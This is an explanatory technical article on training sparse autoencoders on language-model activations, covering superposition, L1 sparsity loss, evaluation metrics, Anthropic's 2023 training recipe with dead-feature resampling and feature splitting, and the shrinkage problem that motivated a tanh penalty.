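# Training sparse autoencoders on language models: Anthropic's recipes, gated variants and dictionary size

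## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its quality is measured

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. Much of current practice goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published different ways of training them, which can be compared using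 a few equations and measurements.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector and written $\mathbf{x}$. Some activation vectors contain the outputs of the neurons in an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, the part of a transformer made of ordinary neurons. Others come from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

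Interpreting $\mathbf{x}$ one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this hypothesis, a model gives each concept its own direction and has many more concepts than dimensions. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but can fit far more that are almost perpendicular. Since the directions overlap slightly, concepts interfere with each other, and when one is present, several others appear to be faintly present too. Interference stays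 low if concepts are sparse, because two rare concepts seldom occur on the same token. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network that had to store five input variables in two dimensions. When the variables were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored additional ones at oblique angles.

Real language models may not fully fit this hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, summarized in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2024), found that two open models represent the days of the week on a circle, so a single direction cannot express which day it is. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) accepts that some concepts have such complicated geometry but still describes sparse methods as useful for finding local structure. The case for autoencoders also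 does not depend on the hypothesis. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if it missed part of the model's computation.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, the task is to find the set. Let $n$ be the length of $\mathbf{x}$ and $m$ the number of hidden units in the autoencoder. Normally $m$ is much larger than $n$, and the ratio $m/n$ is the expansion factor. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into $m$ feature activations, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

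$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Each of the $m$ rows of the encoder matrix $W_e$ is a detector for one feature. The encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ raises or lowers each detector's output. The decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The input to the ReLU is the pre-activation; ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has $m$ columns, which together form the dictionary. Column $i$, written $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the direction of feature $i$, and the activation $f_i$ is the amount of $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

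A feature, in this usage, is a hidden unit together with its direction. Nothing in the definition guarantees that a person can interpret it.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimize a loss, averaged over a large collection of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations and weighted by the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the data. If the activation vectors and the feature activations all double, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles.

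We can work through a small example by hand, with two dimensions and three features. The dictionary directions are $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(-0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. Each has length 1, and they are roughly a third of a turn apart. Each encoder row equals the matching direction, each encoder bias is $-0.2$, and the decoder bias is zero. The input is $\mathbf{x}=(-1.2,\,1.6)$, which is twice $\mathbf{d}_2$.

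- The pre-activations are $-1.4$, $1.8$ and $-0.76$, so after ReLU $\mathbf{f}=(0,\,1.8,\,0)$.
- The reconstruction is $1.8\,\mathbf{d}_2=(-1.08,\,1.44)$.
- The squared error is $0.12^2+0.16^2=0.04$.
- The sum of the activations is $1.8$. With $\lambda=0.4$ the L1 cost is $0.72$ and the total loss $0.76$.

Other activations, such as $(0,\,2,\,0)$ and $(1.2,\,3,\,1)$, would reproduce $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly. The second works because the three directions cancel one another in the proportions 1.2 to 1 to 1. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many such solutions, all with zero squared error. The L1 penalty distinguishes between them, giving a loss of $0.80$ for the first and $2.08$ for the second. It also makes the loss lower for an activation of 1.8 than for the correct value of 2, an underestimate known as shrinkage.

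The same dictionary shows why sparsity matters. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, so that $\mathbf{x}=(0.4,\,0.8)$. Their directions partly cancel, and the encoder gives each an activation of only 0.2. A simple encoder works well when concepts appear one at a time, but it works poorly when their directions interfere like this.

### Why L1 stands in for a count

Researchers want to keep the number of active features small. The average of this number over tokens is called L0. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, so it needs the loss to have a slope. A count has no useful slope. If the activation in the example drops from 1.8 to 1.7, one feature is still active and the count stays the same. The count changes only at zero, where it jumps and has no slope. A penalty on L0 would therefore give ordinary gradient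 descent no information about how to make the features sparser.

The L1 penalty has a constant slope for active features. It adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of activation, so it pushes weak activations toward zero as hard as strong ones. A feature stays active only where activating it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$ per unit.

The L1 penalty depends on how strongly features activate as well as how many are active, which is why Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call it an imperfect approximation of L0. Halving every feature activation and doubling every decoder column also halves the L1 penalty, even though the reconstruction and L0 stay the same. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder column at length 1. Later designs prevented it in other ways, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues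 (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, returned to penalizing L0 itself, using a substitute gradient because L0 has no usable one.

### Measuring a trained autoencoder

L0 measures sparsity across the whole dictionary, while feature density measures it for a single feature, as the fraction of tokens on which that feature is active. The densities of all the features add up to L0, so an autoencoder with 131,072 features and an L0 of 33 has an average density of about one token in 4,000. Densities can vary widely around this average, since a few features may be active on one token in ten while thousands never activate. Features that never activate over a large sample are called dead. Bricken and colleagues checked 100 million examples, whereas Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, checked 10 million tokens. Some features counted as dead in a smaller sample are merely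 rare.

For reconstruction, the raw squared error depends on the scale of the activation vectors. Gao and colleagues therefore divide it by the error of always guessing the average vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{normalized error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. A normalized error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than the constant guess. Many papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus the normalized error. Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, so the normalized error was at most 0.35.

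A small error can still fall on something the language model needs. Loss recovered tests for this by putting the reconstructions into the running model in place of the original activation vectors. Let $CE$ be the model's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{CE(\hat{\mathbf{x}})-CE(\mathbf{x})}{CE(\mathbf{0})-CE(\mathbf{x})}$$

$CE(\mathbf{x})$ is the cross-entropy loss of the unmodified model, $CE(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$ is the loss when reconstructions replace the original activations, and $CE(\mathbf{0})$ is the loss when the activation vector is set to zero, which researchers call ablation. If these losses were 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the loss recovered would be 90%.

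Loss recovered can be misleading because its baseline sets the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues report that their largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A score of 98% for the residual stream is also hard to compare with 98% for one MLP layer, because removing an MLP layer generally does less damage.

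Sparsity and reconstruction pull against each other, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April gave these results for the residual stream of a four-layer model, with 131,072 features in every run:

| $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalized error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

Plotting L0 against error for runs like these gives a curve called the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. A new training method is a Pareto improvement if it has less error than the old method at every level of sparsity. Most claims of progress since 2023 are claims of a Pareto improvement.

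Such curves have two limitations. First, L0 can be unstable. Anthropic's team found cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Second, at the far end of the frontier, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without being informative. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every possible activation vector its own dictionary entry, with only one active feature per token (an L0 of 1).

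### The missing yardstick

None of these numbers measures whether the features are the right ones. Bricken and colleagues tried to find one that would by scoring each dictionary on the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. But runs with hundreds of active features per token could score better than sparser runs, and the score did not generally track how interpretable the features looked. They instead read features by eye, checked densities and reconstruction error, and tested on toy models where the answer was known. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy because low values tended to go with interpretable features, but they had "little confidence that it is optimal."

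Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 described a different sparsity penalty that improved both proxy measures, L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but made the features much harder to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial activation vectors built from 3,200 known directions. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. Researchers can't run this check on a real language model because its true directions are unknown, so they have assembled suites of indirect tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found two of the tests in the standard suite unfit for use.

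It is not settled whether there are right features to find. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did have one independent kind of evidence for individual features. Their autoencoder never receives any information about what the rest of the model does with $\mathbf{x}$, so if switching off a feature for Arabic script makes the model worse at predicting Arabic script, the training objective alone cannot have produced that agreement. But choosing a training recipe requires ranking whole dictionaries, each with perhaps a million features, and this evidence does not do that.

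The designs came from three laboratories, in this order:

- **October 2023, Anthropic:** the first full recipe, for a one-layer model.
- **February 2024, Anthropic:** the alternative penalty, based on the tanh function, which the team then set aside.
- **April 2024, Anthropic:** a revised recipe with a new form of the L1 penalty.
- **April 2024, Google DeepMind:** gated autoencoders, which decide whether a feature is active separately from how strongly.
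- **May 2024, Anthropic:** autoencoders with up to 34 million features, for Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **June 2024, OpenAI:** TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and GPT-4, which keep only the K largest pre-activations on each token. Makhzani and Frey had proposed the idea in 2013, before today's language models.
- **June 2024, Anthropic:** a comparison of its standard autoencoders with its own replications of the gated and TopK designs.
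- **July 2024, Google DeepMind:** JumpReLU autoencoders, which give each feature a learned threshold.
- **January 2025, Anthropic:** a recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that adopts JumpReLU from Google DeepMind and combines it with a tanh penalty.

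## The October 2023 recipe for a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues published their recipe in October 2023, with a long appendix of training advice. They applied it to a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions, which is about the simplest language model in which superposition is a problem. A model this small probably uses fewer concepts than a large one, so a dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover most of them. The small size also let the team train the model on 100 billion tokens, far more than a model of that size needed, in the hope of getting cleaner representations. The step from the MLP layer to the model's predictions is nearly linear, so they could read off which next tokens each feature makes more likely.

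To collect training data, Anthropic's team ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. For 250 tokens in each passage, they kept the outputs of the 512 neurons after ReLU. This gave 10 billion activation vectors, which they shuffled so that every batch mixed many passages. They then trained each autoencoder for one million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, about 8.2 billion in all, without repeating any. The team thought the features looked sharper with more data. They also list repeated data and too many tokens from one passage among the causes of dead features.

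The dictionaries ranged from 512 features (an expansion factor of 1) to 131,072 (a factor of 256). The most closely studied run, A/1, had 4,096 features and recovered 79% of the loss, while the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. One author scored samples for interpretability without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for A/1's features and 0 for neurons.

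This loss averages the squared error over the 512 entries of the vector but sums the L1 penalty over features. The largest run's $\lambda$ of 0.004 is therefore equivalent to $0.004 \times 512 \approx 2$ in the loss given earlier, which sums the squared error.

The recipe modifies a plain autoencoder in several ways, and the evidence for each modification is thin. The team added them at different times, they can interact, and the appendix offers "intuition and anecdotal evidence" in place of tests that remove one ingredient at a time. A parallel project makes a useful comparison. Another group had just published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, and one of its members, Robert Huben (2023), in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, set the two methods side by side:

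| | Bricken and colleagues | Huben's group |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | MLP neurons, one-layer model | Residual stream, models of 6 and 24 layers |
| Training data | 8 billion tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate | Shared |
| Biases | Encoder and decoder | Encoder only |
| Dead features | Resampled | Left alone |

Huben's group used none of these refinements and still found interpretable features. Each refinement is therefore justified only if it produces more good features or better ones.

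### Why an autoencoder and not a stronger algorithm

Dictionary learning is much older than language models. Its hard part is finding the sparse activations that produce a particular $\mathbf{x}$ from given feature directions. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method handles every large case efficiently. Classic algorithms approximate the answer by running a search for each vector. A sparse autoencoder instead computes the activations with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as trading accuracy for speed, since the encoder may not return the best sparse answer.

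Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before settling on the autoencoder. They wanted a method that could scale, because they thought that finding the features of a model trained on diverse text would take billions of examples. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", since a powerful search could recover features that the language model itself cannot read from its activation vectors. An autoencoder's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at pulling features out of superposition.

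O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU can't recover every sparse combination of features, even when a better algorithm could. The pre-activations are a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$, so they vary in at most $n$ dimensions, however many features there are. Applying a ReLU to each one separately can't restore the missing information. In their tests on GPT-2, encoders with extra layers produced more interpretable features than the standard one. This is only partial evidence against the "too strong" worry, because the language model may never use an interpretable feature, and an encoder with a few extra layers is much weaker than a full search.

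The scaling argument is also weaker now. *DB-KSVD* (2025) adapted a classic algorithm and ran it on activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, with dictionaries of up to 16,384 features. The vectors had length 2,304, more than four times the length of those in the 2023 work. But the run used 2.6 million vectors, roughly one for every 3,000 that Bricken and colleagues used, so it doesn't show that such methods can handle billions of examples.

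Some second-hand evidence suggests that better reconstruction alone would not have helped the team. In the discussion under Huben's post, one of his coauthors said that Anthropic had found dictionaries from FISTA, a classic algorithm, less useful than those from autoencoders, even though the FISTA dictionaries reconstructed better at the same sparsity.

### The shared bias

On paper, subtracting the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ before encoding adds nothing, because it only shifts the encoder bias by a constant:

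$$W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e = W_e\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{b}_e - W_e\mathbf{b}_d)$$

Adding a learned bias at both ends of the autoencoder changes where training starts and how it proceeds. On toy problems, Bricken and colleagues could not reproduce the results they expected until they added these biases. They made the two biases equal and opposite, and started them at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors.

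The 2023 paper gives no theory of why this starting point should help. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, supply one. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average activation vector and $\mathbf{w}_i$ the encoder row of feature $i$. If all biases start at zero, the first pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

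The first part is the same for every token. Suppose one entry of $\mathbf{x}$ is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. If a feature's random initial weight on that entry is $-0.01$, the entry adds a constant of about $-10$ to its pre-activation. No ordinary input can raise the pre-activation above zero, so the feature is dead before training begins. A weight of $+0.01$ would instead make the feature active on every input.

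Simon and colleagues measure the size of the problem by $\gamma$, the length of the average vector divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For random initial weights and a sample of 100,000 tokens, they derive the share of features that start dead under a ReLU:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is negligible at $\gamma=1$, about 20% at $\gamma=5$ and 39% at $\gamma=15$, and it approaches one half as $\gamma$ grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the actual death rate was 0.82.

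Features that start dead can recover only through the shared bias $\mathbf{b}_d$. Their own weights receive no gradient, but gradients from the live features keep updating $\mathbf{b}_d$, which shifts every pre-activation. With a large $\gamma$, recovery takes longer than any practical training run. Starting $\mathbf{b}_d$ at the center of the data removes the constant part immediately.

It is unclear how much centering mattered in 2023. Simon and colleagues found the highest rates of dead features in models of proteins and images. They could train autoencoders with no dead features on every language model they tried, and centering changed little on GPT-2. However, they mostly studied residual streams rather than the outputs of neurons after a ReLU, which are never negative and so always have an average above zero. They report that Anthropic left centering out of its later releases.

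### Separate encoder and decoder weights

Many older autoencoders tie their encoder and decoder weights, so that each encoder row equals the matching decoder column. Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied and found that the two sets diverged in a useful way during training.

To see why, suppose two features have similar directions, $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2=(0.8,\,0.6)$, and an input contains only the first, $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{d}_1$. With tied weights and no bias, the pre-activations are 1 and 0.8, so the second feature activates strongly even though it is absent. A bias of $-0.8$ would remove this false activation, but would also cut the second feature's activation to 0.2 when it is present. If the encoder rows are instead $(1,\,-1.33)$ and $(0,\,1.67)$, the input $\mathbf{d}_1$ gives 1 and 0, and the input $\mathbf{d}_2$ gives 0 and 1. Each encoder row has tilted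 away from the other feature's direction, and its cosine similarity with its own decoder column has dropped from 1 to 0.6.

The team saw this tilt in A/1, among three features for different kinds of base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). Their decoder columns are close together, but their encoder rows are further apart. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2023) measured the tilt across a whole dictionary in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights. He describes the decoder weights as the direction that represents a feature and the encoder weights as the best direction for detecting it amid interference.

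Huben pointed out that tied weights make it easier to interpret switching a feature off. If a feature is active at strength 5 and an experimenter subtracts 5 times its direction, a tied encoder without biases will then give exactly zero for that feature. An untied encoder may give another value, because it measures the feature along a different direction. Huben wanted to choose between the two by comparing how interpretable their features are, but he thought the available measures were too crude.

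### Unit-length columns and the Adam step

Bricken and colleagues first kept every decoder column at length 1 by rescaling it after each training step, but they found that this interacted badly with Adam, the optimizer they used.

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of the next step. The L1 penalty puts constant pressure on the columns to grow, since longer columns allow smaller activations. Rescaling throws that growth away each time, but Adam's averages still include it, so the optimizer works from a gradient that differs from the one that takes effect. The remedy is to remove the part of the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ that lies along the column $\mathbf{d}$ before Adam receives it:

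$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} - (\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

The team reports a "small but real" reduction in total loss. The columns must still be rescaled to length 1, since even a step at right angles to a column makes it slightly longer. Nanda left out the rescaling by mistake, and his columns drifted away from that length. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe removed the length constraint.

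### Resampling dead features

Some features stop activating during training, and a ReLU gives them no gradient with which to recover. Bricken and colleagues recycled them by pointing them at whatever the autoencoder was reconstructing badly:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list every feature that has not been active in the previous 12,500 steps. That is a test on about 100 million activation vectors.
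2. Compute the loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
4. For each dead feature, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the feature's new decoder column.
5. Use the same input as the new encoder row, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the live features' encoder rows. Set the encoder bias to zero.
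6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that has changed.

The factor of 0.2 keeps the disturbance small by making a new feature respond only weakly to inputs like the one that seeded it. Training can then strengthen the feature if it proves useful. The optimizer state is reset because its old averages were computed for a feature that no longer exists. After step 100,000, the run has 900,000 steps left to settle.

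Resampling worked better than leaving dead features alone or giving them new random weights. But it caused sudden spikes in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. The team expected someone to find a better method, and by February 2024 Anthropic was experimenting with ghost gradients, an artificial training signal for dead features.

Tests outside Anthropic broadly support resampling. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Arthur Conmy (2023) trained autoencoders on another one-layer model and ranked the ingredients by their effect on L0 and loss recovered, with dictionary size first and resampling second. Loss recovered jumped at almost every resampling point, while L0 rose sharply and then fell back to slightly above its previous level. With 131,072 features, plain random reinitialization recovered much less of the loss than a version of Anthropic's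 resampling procedure.

Conmy also found that it helped to cut the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raise it again over 1,000 steps, which the original recipe doesn't do. Most surprisingly, his three runs without shuffling did better than his best runs with it, although Bricken and colleagues had been careful to mix passages within a batch. He did not recommend dropping shuffling on that evidence. Most of his runs covered only about 245 million tokens, and he did not measure interpretability.

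Resampling did not always keep features alive. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, followed the recipe closely on Pythia-70m, an open model with six layers. With 8,192 features, between 59% and nearly 100% were alive at the end of training, depending on the layer. With 32,768 features and three times the L1 penalty, only 12–23% were alive, and they thought the penalty had been too high. Some of their smaller dictionaries also had a cluster of features that were active far too often. They wondered, "with very low confidence", whether resampling at step 90,000 of 100,000 had caused this, since new features tend to start out very active.

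### The ultralow-density cluster

Counting dead features understates how much of the dictionary is wasted. Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of feature density on a logarithmic scale and often found two humps. In one run, one hump lay around a density of $10^{-5}$ and the other around $10^{-7}$, or one token in ten million. Almost all the features in the denser group were interpretable, but almost none in the other group were. The team called the second group the ultralow-density cluster and suspected that it came from the autoencoder's training rather than from the transformer.

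The A/1 dictionary had 168 dead features and 292 in the ultralow-density cluster, together 11% of its features. "Towards Monosemanticity" left all of them out of its interpretability scores. In very wide dictionaries, most features fell in this cluster, so widening the dictionary mostly added useless features.

Nanda found the same cluster when he replicated the work. He trained 16,384 features on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, using 2 billion tokens, and recovered 92% of the loss. None of his features were dead, but about 60% had densities below $10^{-4}$. Removing all of these low-density features lowered the loss recovered by only one percentage point. His 60% is not directly comparable with A/1's 7%, because his density cutoff was a hundred times higher and he resampled with plain random weights.

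Nanda was puzzled that the rare features had nearly the same encoder weights. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average direction was above 0.95, and on one input 95% of them were active at once, but their decoder columns had no common direction. A second autoencoder with a different random seed learned nearly the same encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96. Nanda couldn't work out what the direction meant. When he forced a new autoencoder to avoid it, another cluster formed along a different direction.

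A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these features were dying but not yet dead. When a useless feature activates, the L1 penalty changes its encoder weights so that it activates less. This only happens when the feature activates, so the feature changes more slowly as its activations become rarer. All such features would converge on whatever direction keeps nearly all the data below the threshold. If training rules out one such direction, there may well be another. This explanation fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that longer training kills more of the cluster.

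In February 2024 Anthropic traced the common direction to the shared bias. Some of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active over the whole dataset. For such a neuron $j$ the activation $x_j$ is close to zero, but the encoder receives $x_j - b_j$, where $b_j$ is that neuron's entry in the decoder bias. Its contribution to a feature's pre-activation is then nearly constant:

$$w_j\,(x_j-b_j) \approx -w_j b_j$$

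A weight with the same sign as $b_j$ therefore acts as an extra negative bias. Twenty such neurons, each with a weight of 1 and a $b_j$ of 0.05, would lower the pre-activation by 1. Whenever a gradient step reduces a feature's activation, it lowers the feature's real bias and also strengthens these weights. Almost every feature acquires them. Useful features also have large weights on other neurons, but features that never learned a useful decoder direction have almost no other large weights, so they all look alike.

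The explanation also accounts for the match between random seeds, because the weakly active neurons belong to the transformer and stay the same when the autoencoder's seed changes. Anthropic offered it as a possible explanation in an informal note, with some confirmation on larger models. If it is right, the cluster has no special meaning. The L1 penalty would be making features die before they learn to represent anything, and they would die in the same way because of the shared bias.

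### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues also trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same transformer. They found that a single feature in a small dictionary could become several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. For example, one feature responded to base64 text in the dictionary with 512 features, three did in the one with 4,096, and many more did in the one with 16,384.

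The three base64 features respond to distinct patterns, though they looked redundant at first. One fires mostly on letters and another on single digits. This distinction helps prediction because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is not another digit. The third fires on base64 that encodes ordinary readable text, a property nobody on the team had thought to look for.

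Features can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they don't form a strict tree. In the smallest dictionary, one feature responds to "the" in mathematical writing and raises the probability of words like "denominator". In a larger one, a feature for "the" in machine-learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier" instead. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

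"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that there is an ideal set of features, grouped in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad feature. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than it might seem, because a small dictionary still gives a fair summary.

Bricken and colleagues also recognized that some splitting might be an artifact of the L1 penalty. Suppose the transformer represents "the" and "physics" as two perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Two separate features would have activations adding up to 2. A single feature for "the in physics", pointing along the sum, needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$, so it gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty. They thought that the transformer does represent some of these combinations separately, because this allows sharper predictions than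 adding up the effects of "the" and "physics". They did not show how many of the hundred or so features for "the" result from the penalty, and the same doubt applies to the much wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Larger dictionaries continued to reveal rarer features, so even 131,072 features did not capture everything in a layer of 512 neurons. For a larger model, the authors calculated that an expansion factor of 100 on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would give an autoencoder with a million features and about 20 billion parameters. Learning the rarest features might also require a large part of the language model's training text. They thought that training the autoencoder might take more compute than training the language model.

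## Shrinkage, the tanh penalty and ghost gradients

The L1 penalty in the October recipe makes feature activations too small and kills features. In early 2024 Anthropic's team tried a tanh penalty to fix the small activations and ghost gradients to fix the dead features, but it had given up both by its March update.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Take an input that contains a single feature at strength $s$, with a decoder column of length 1. If the autoencoder gives the feature an activation of $a$, the loss is

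$$(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $a$ is $-2(s-a)+\lambda$, which reaches zero at

$$a = s - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in their paper on gated autoencoders, give the example of $s=1$ and $\lambda=1$, where the best activation is 1/2. The correct activation of 1 has a penalty of 1 and no squared error. An activation of 1/2 has a penalty of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

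The lower activation doesn't improve sparsity, because one feature is active either way and L0 stays at 1. The penalty does make the autoencoder sparser by switching off features weaker than $\lambda/2$, but it also reduces the activation of every feature that stays on by $\lambda/2$. If $k$ perpendicular features are active, this shrinkage adds $k\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error. Weak features shrink by the largest proportion. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% of its activation and a feature of strength 1 loses half.

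Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for shrinkage in Pythia-70m. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the residual stream at each of the model's six layers. The reconstructions averaged 84–89% of the length of the inputs in the first five layers and 99.5% in the last. Short reconstructions are only indirect evidence of shrinkage, since an autoencoder that misses a feature altogether also produces a vector that is too short.

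*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a more direct test, which Gao and colleagues had proposed. The test holds the decoder and each input's set of active features fixed, then searches for the activations that minimize the squared error. For an L1 autoencoder, the search closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, the search improved the reconstruction somewhat but left the average activation unchanged. An imperfect encoder makes some activations too high and others too low, and the L1 penalty consistently lowers them.

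### A penalty that levels off

Anthropic's team had come to believe that shrinkage was one reason its autoencoders recovered less of the loss than it had hoped. In February 2024 it described a replacement for the L1 penalty. For a feature with activation $f$, the cost is

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1. $A$ sets the slope of the penalty at zero, and $B$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. The slope at any activation is $A\,(1-\tanh^2(Bf))$. With $A=1$ and $B=4$, the tanh penalty compares with an L1 penalty of $\lambda=1$ as follows:

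| Activation | L1 cost | L1 slope | Tanh cost | Tanh slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.0013 |

The two penalties push equally hard on a feature on the edge of activating, but the tanh penalty hardly pushes on a strong one. In the single-feature example with $s=1$, the best activation rises from 0.5 to 0.999. Because each feature's penalty levels off at $A/B$, the total is roughly $A/B$ times the number of strongly active features, which makes it a much better proxy for L0 than the sum of the activations.

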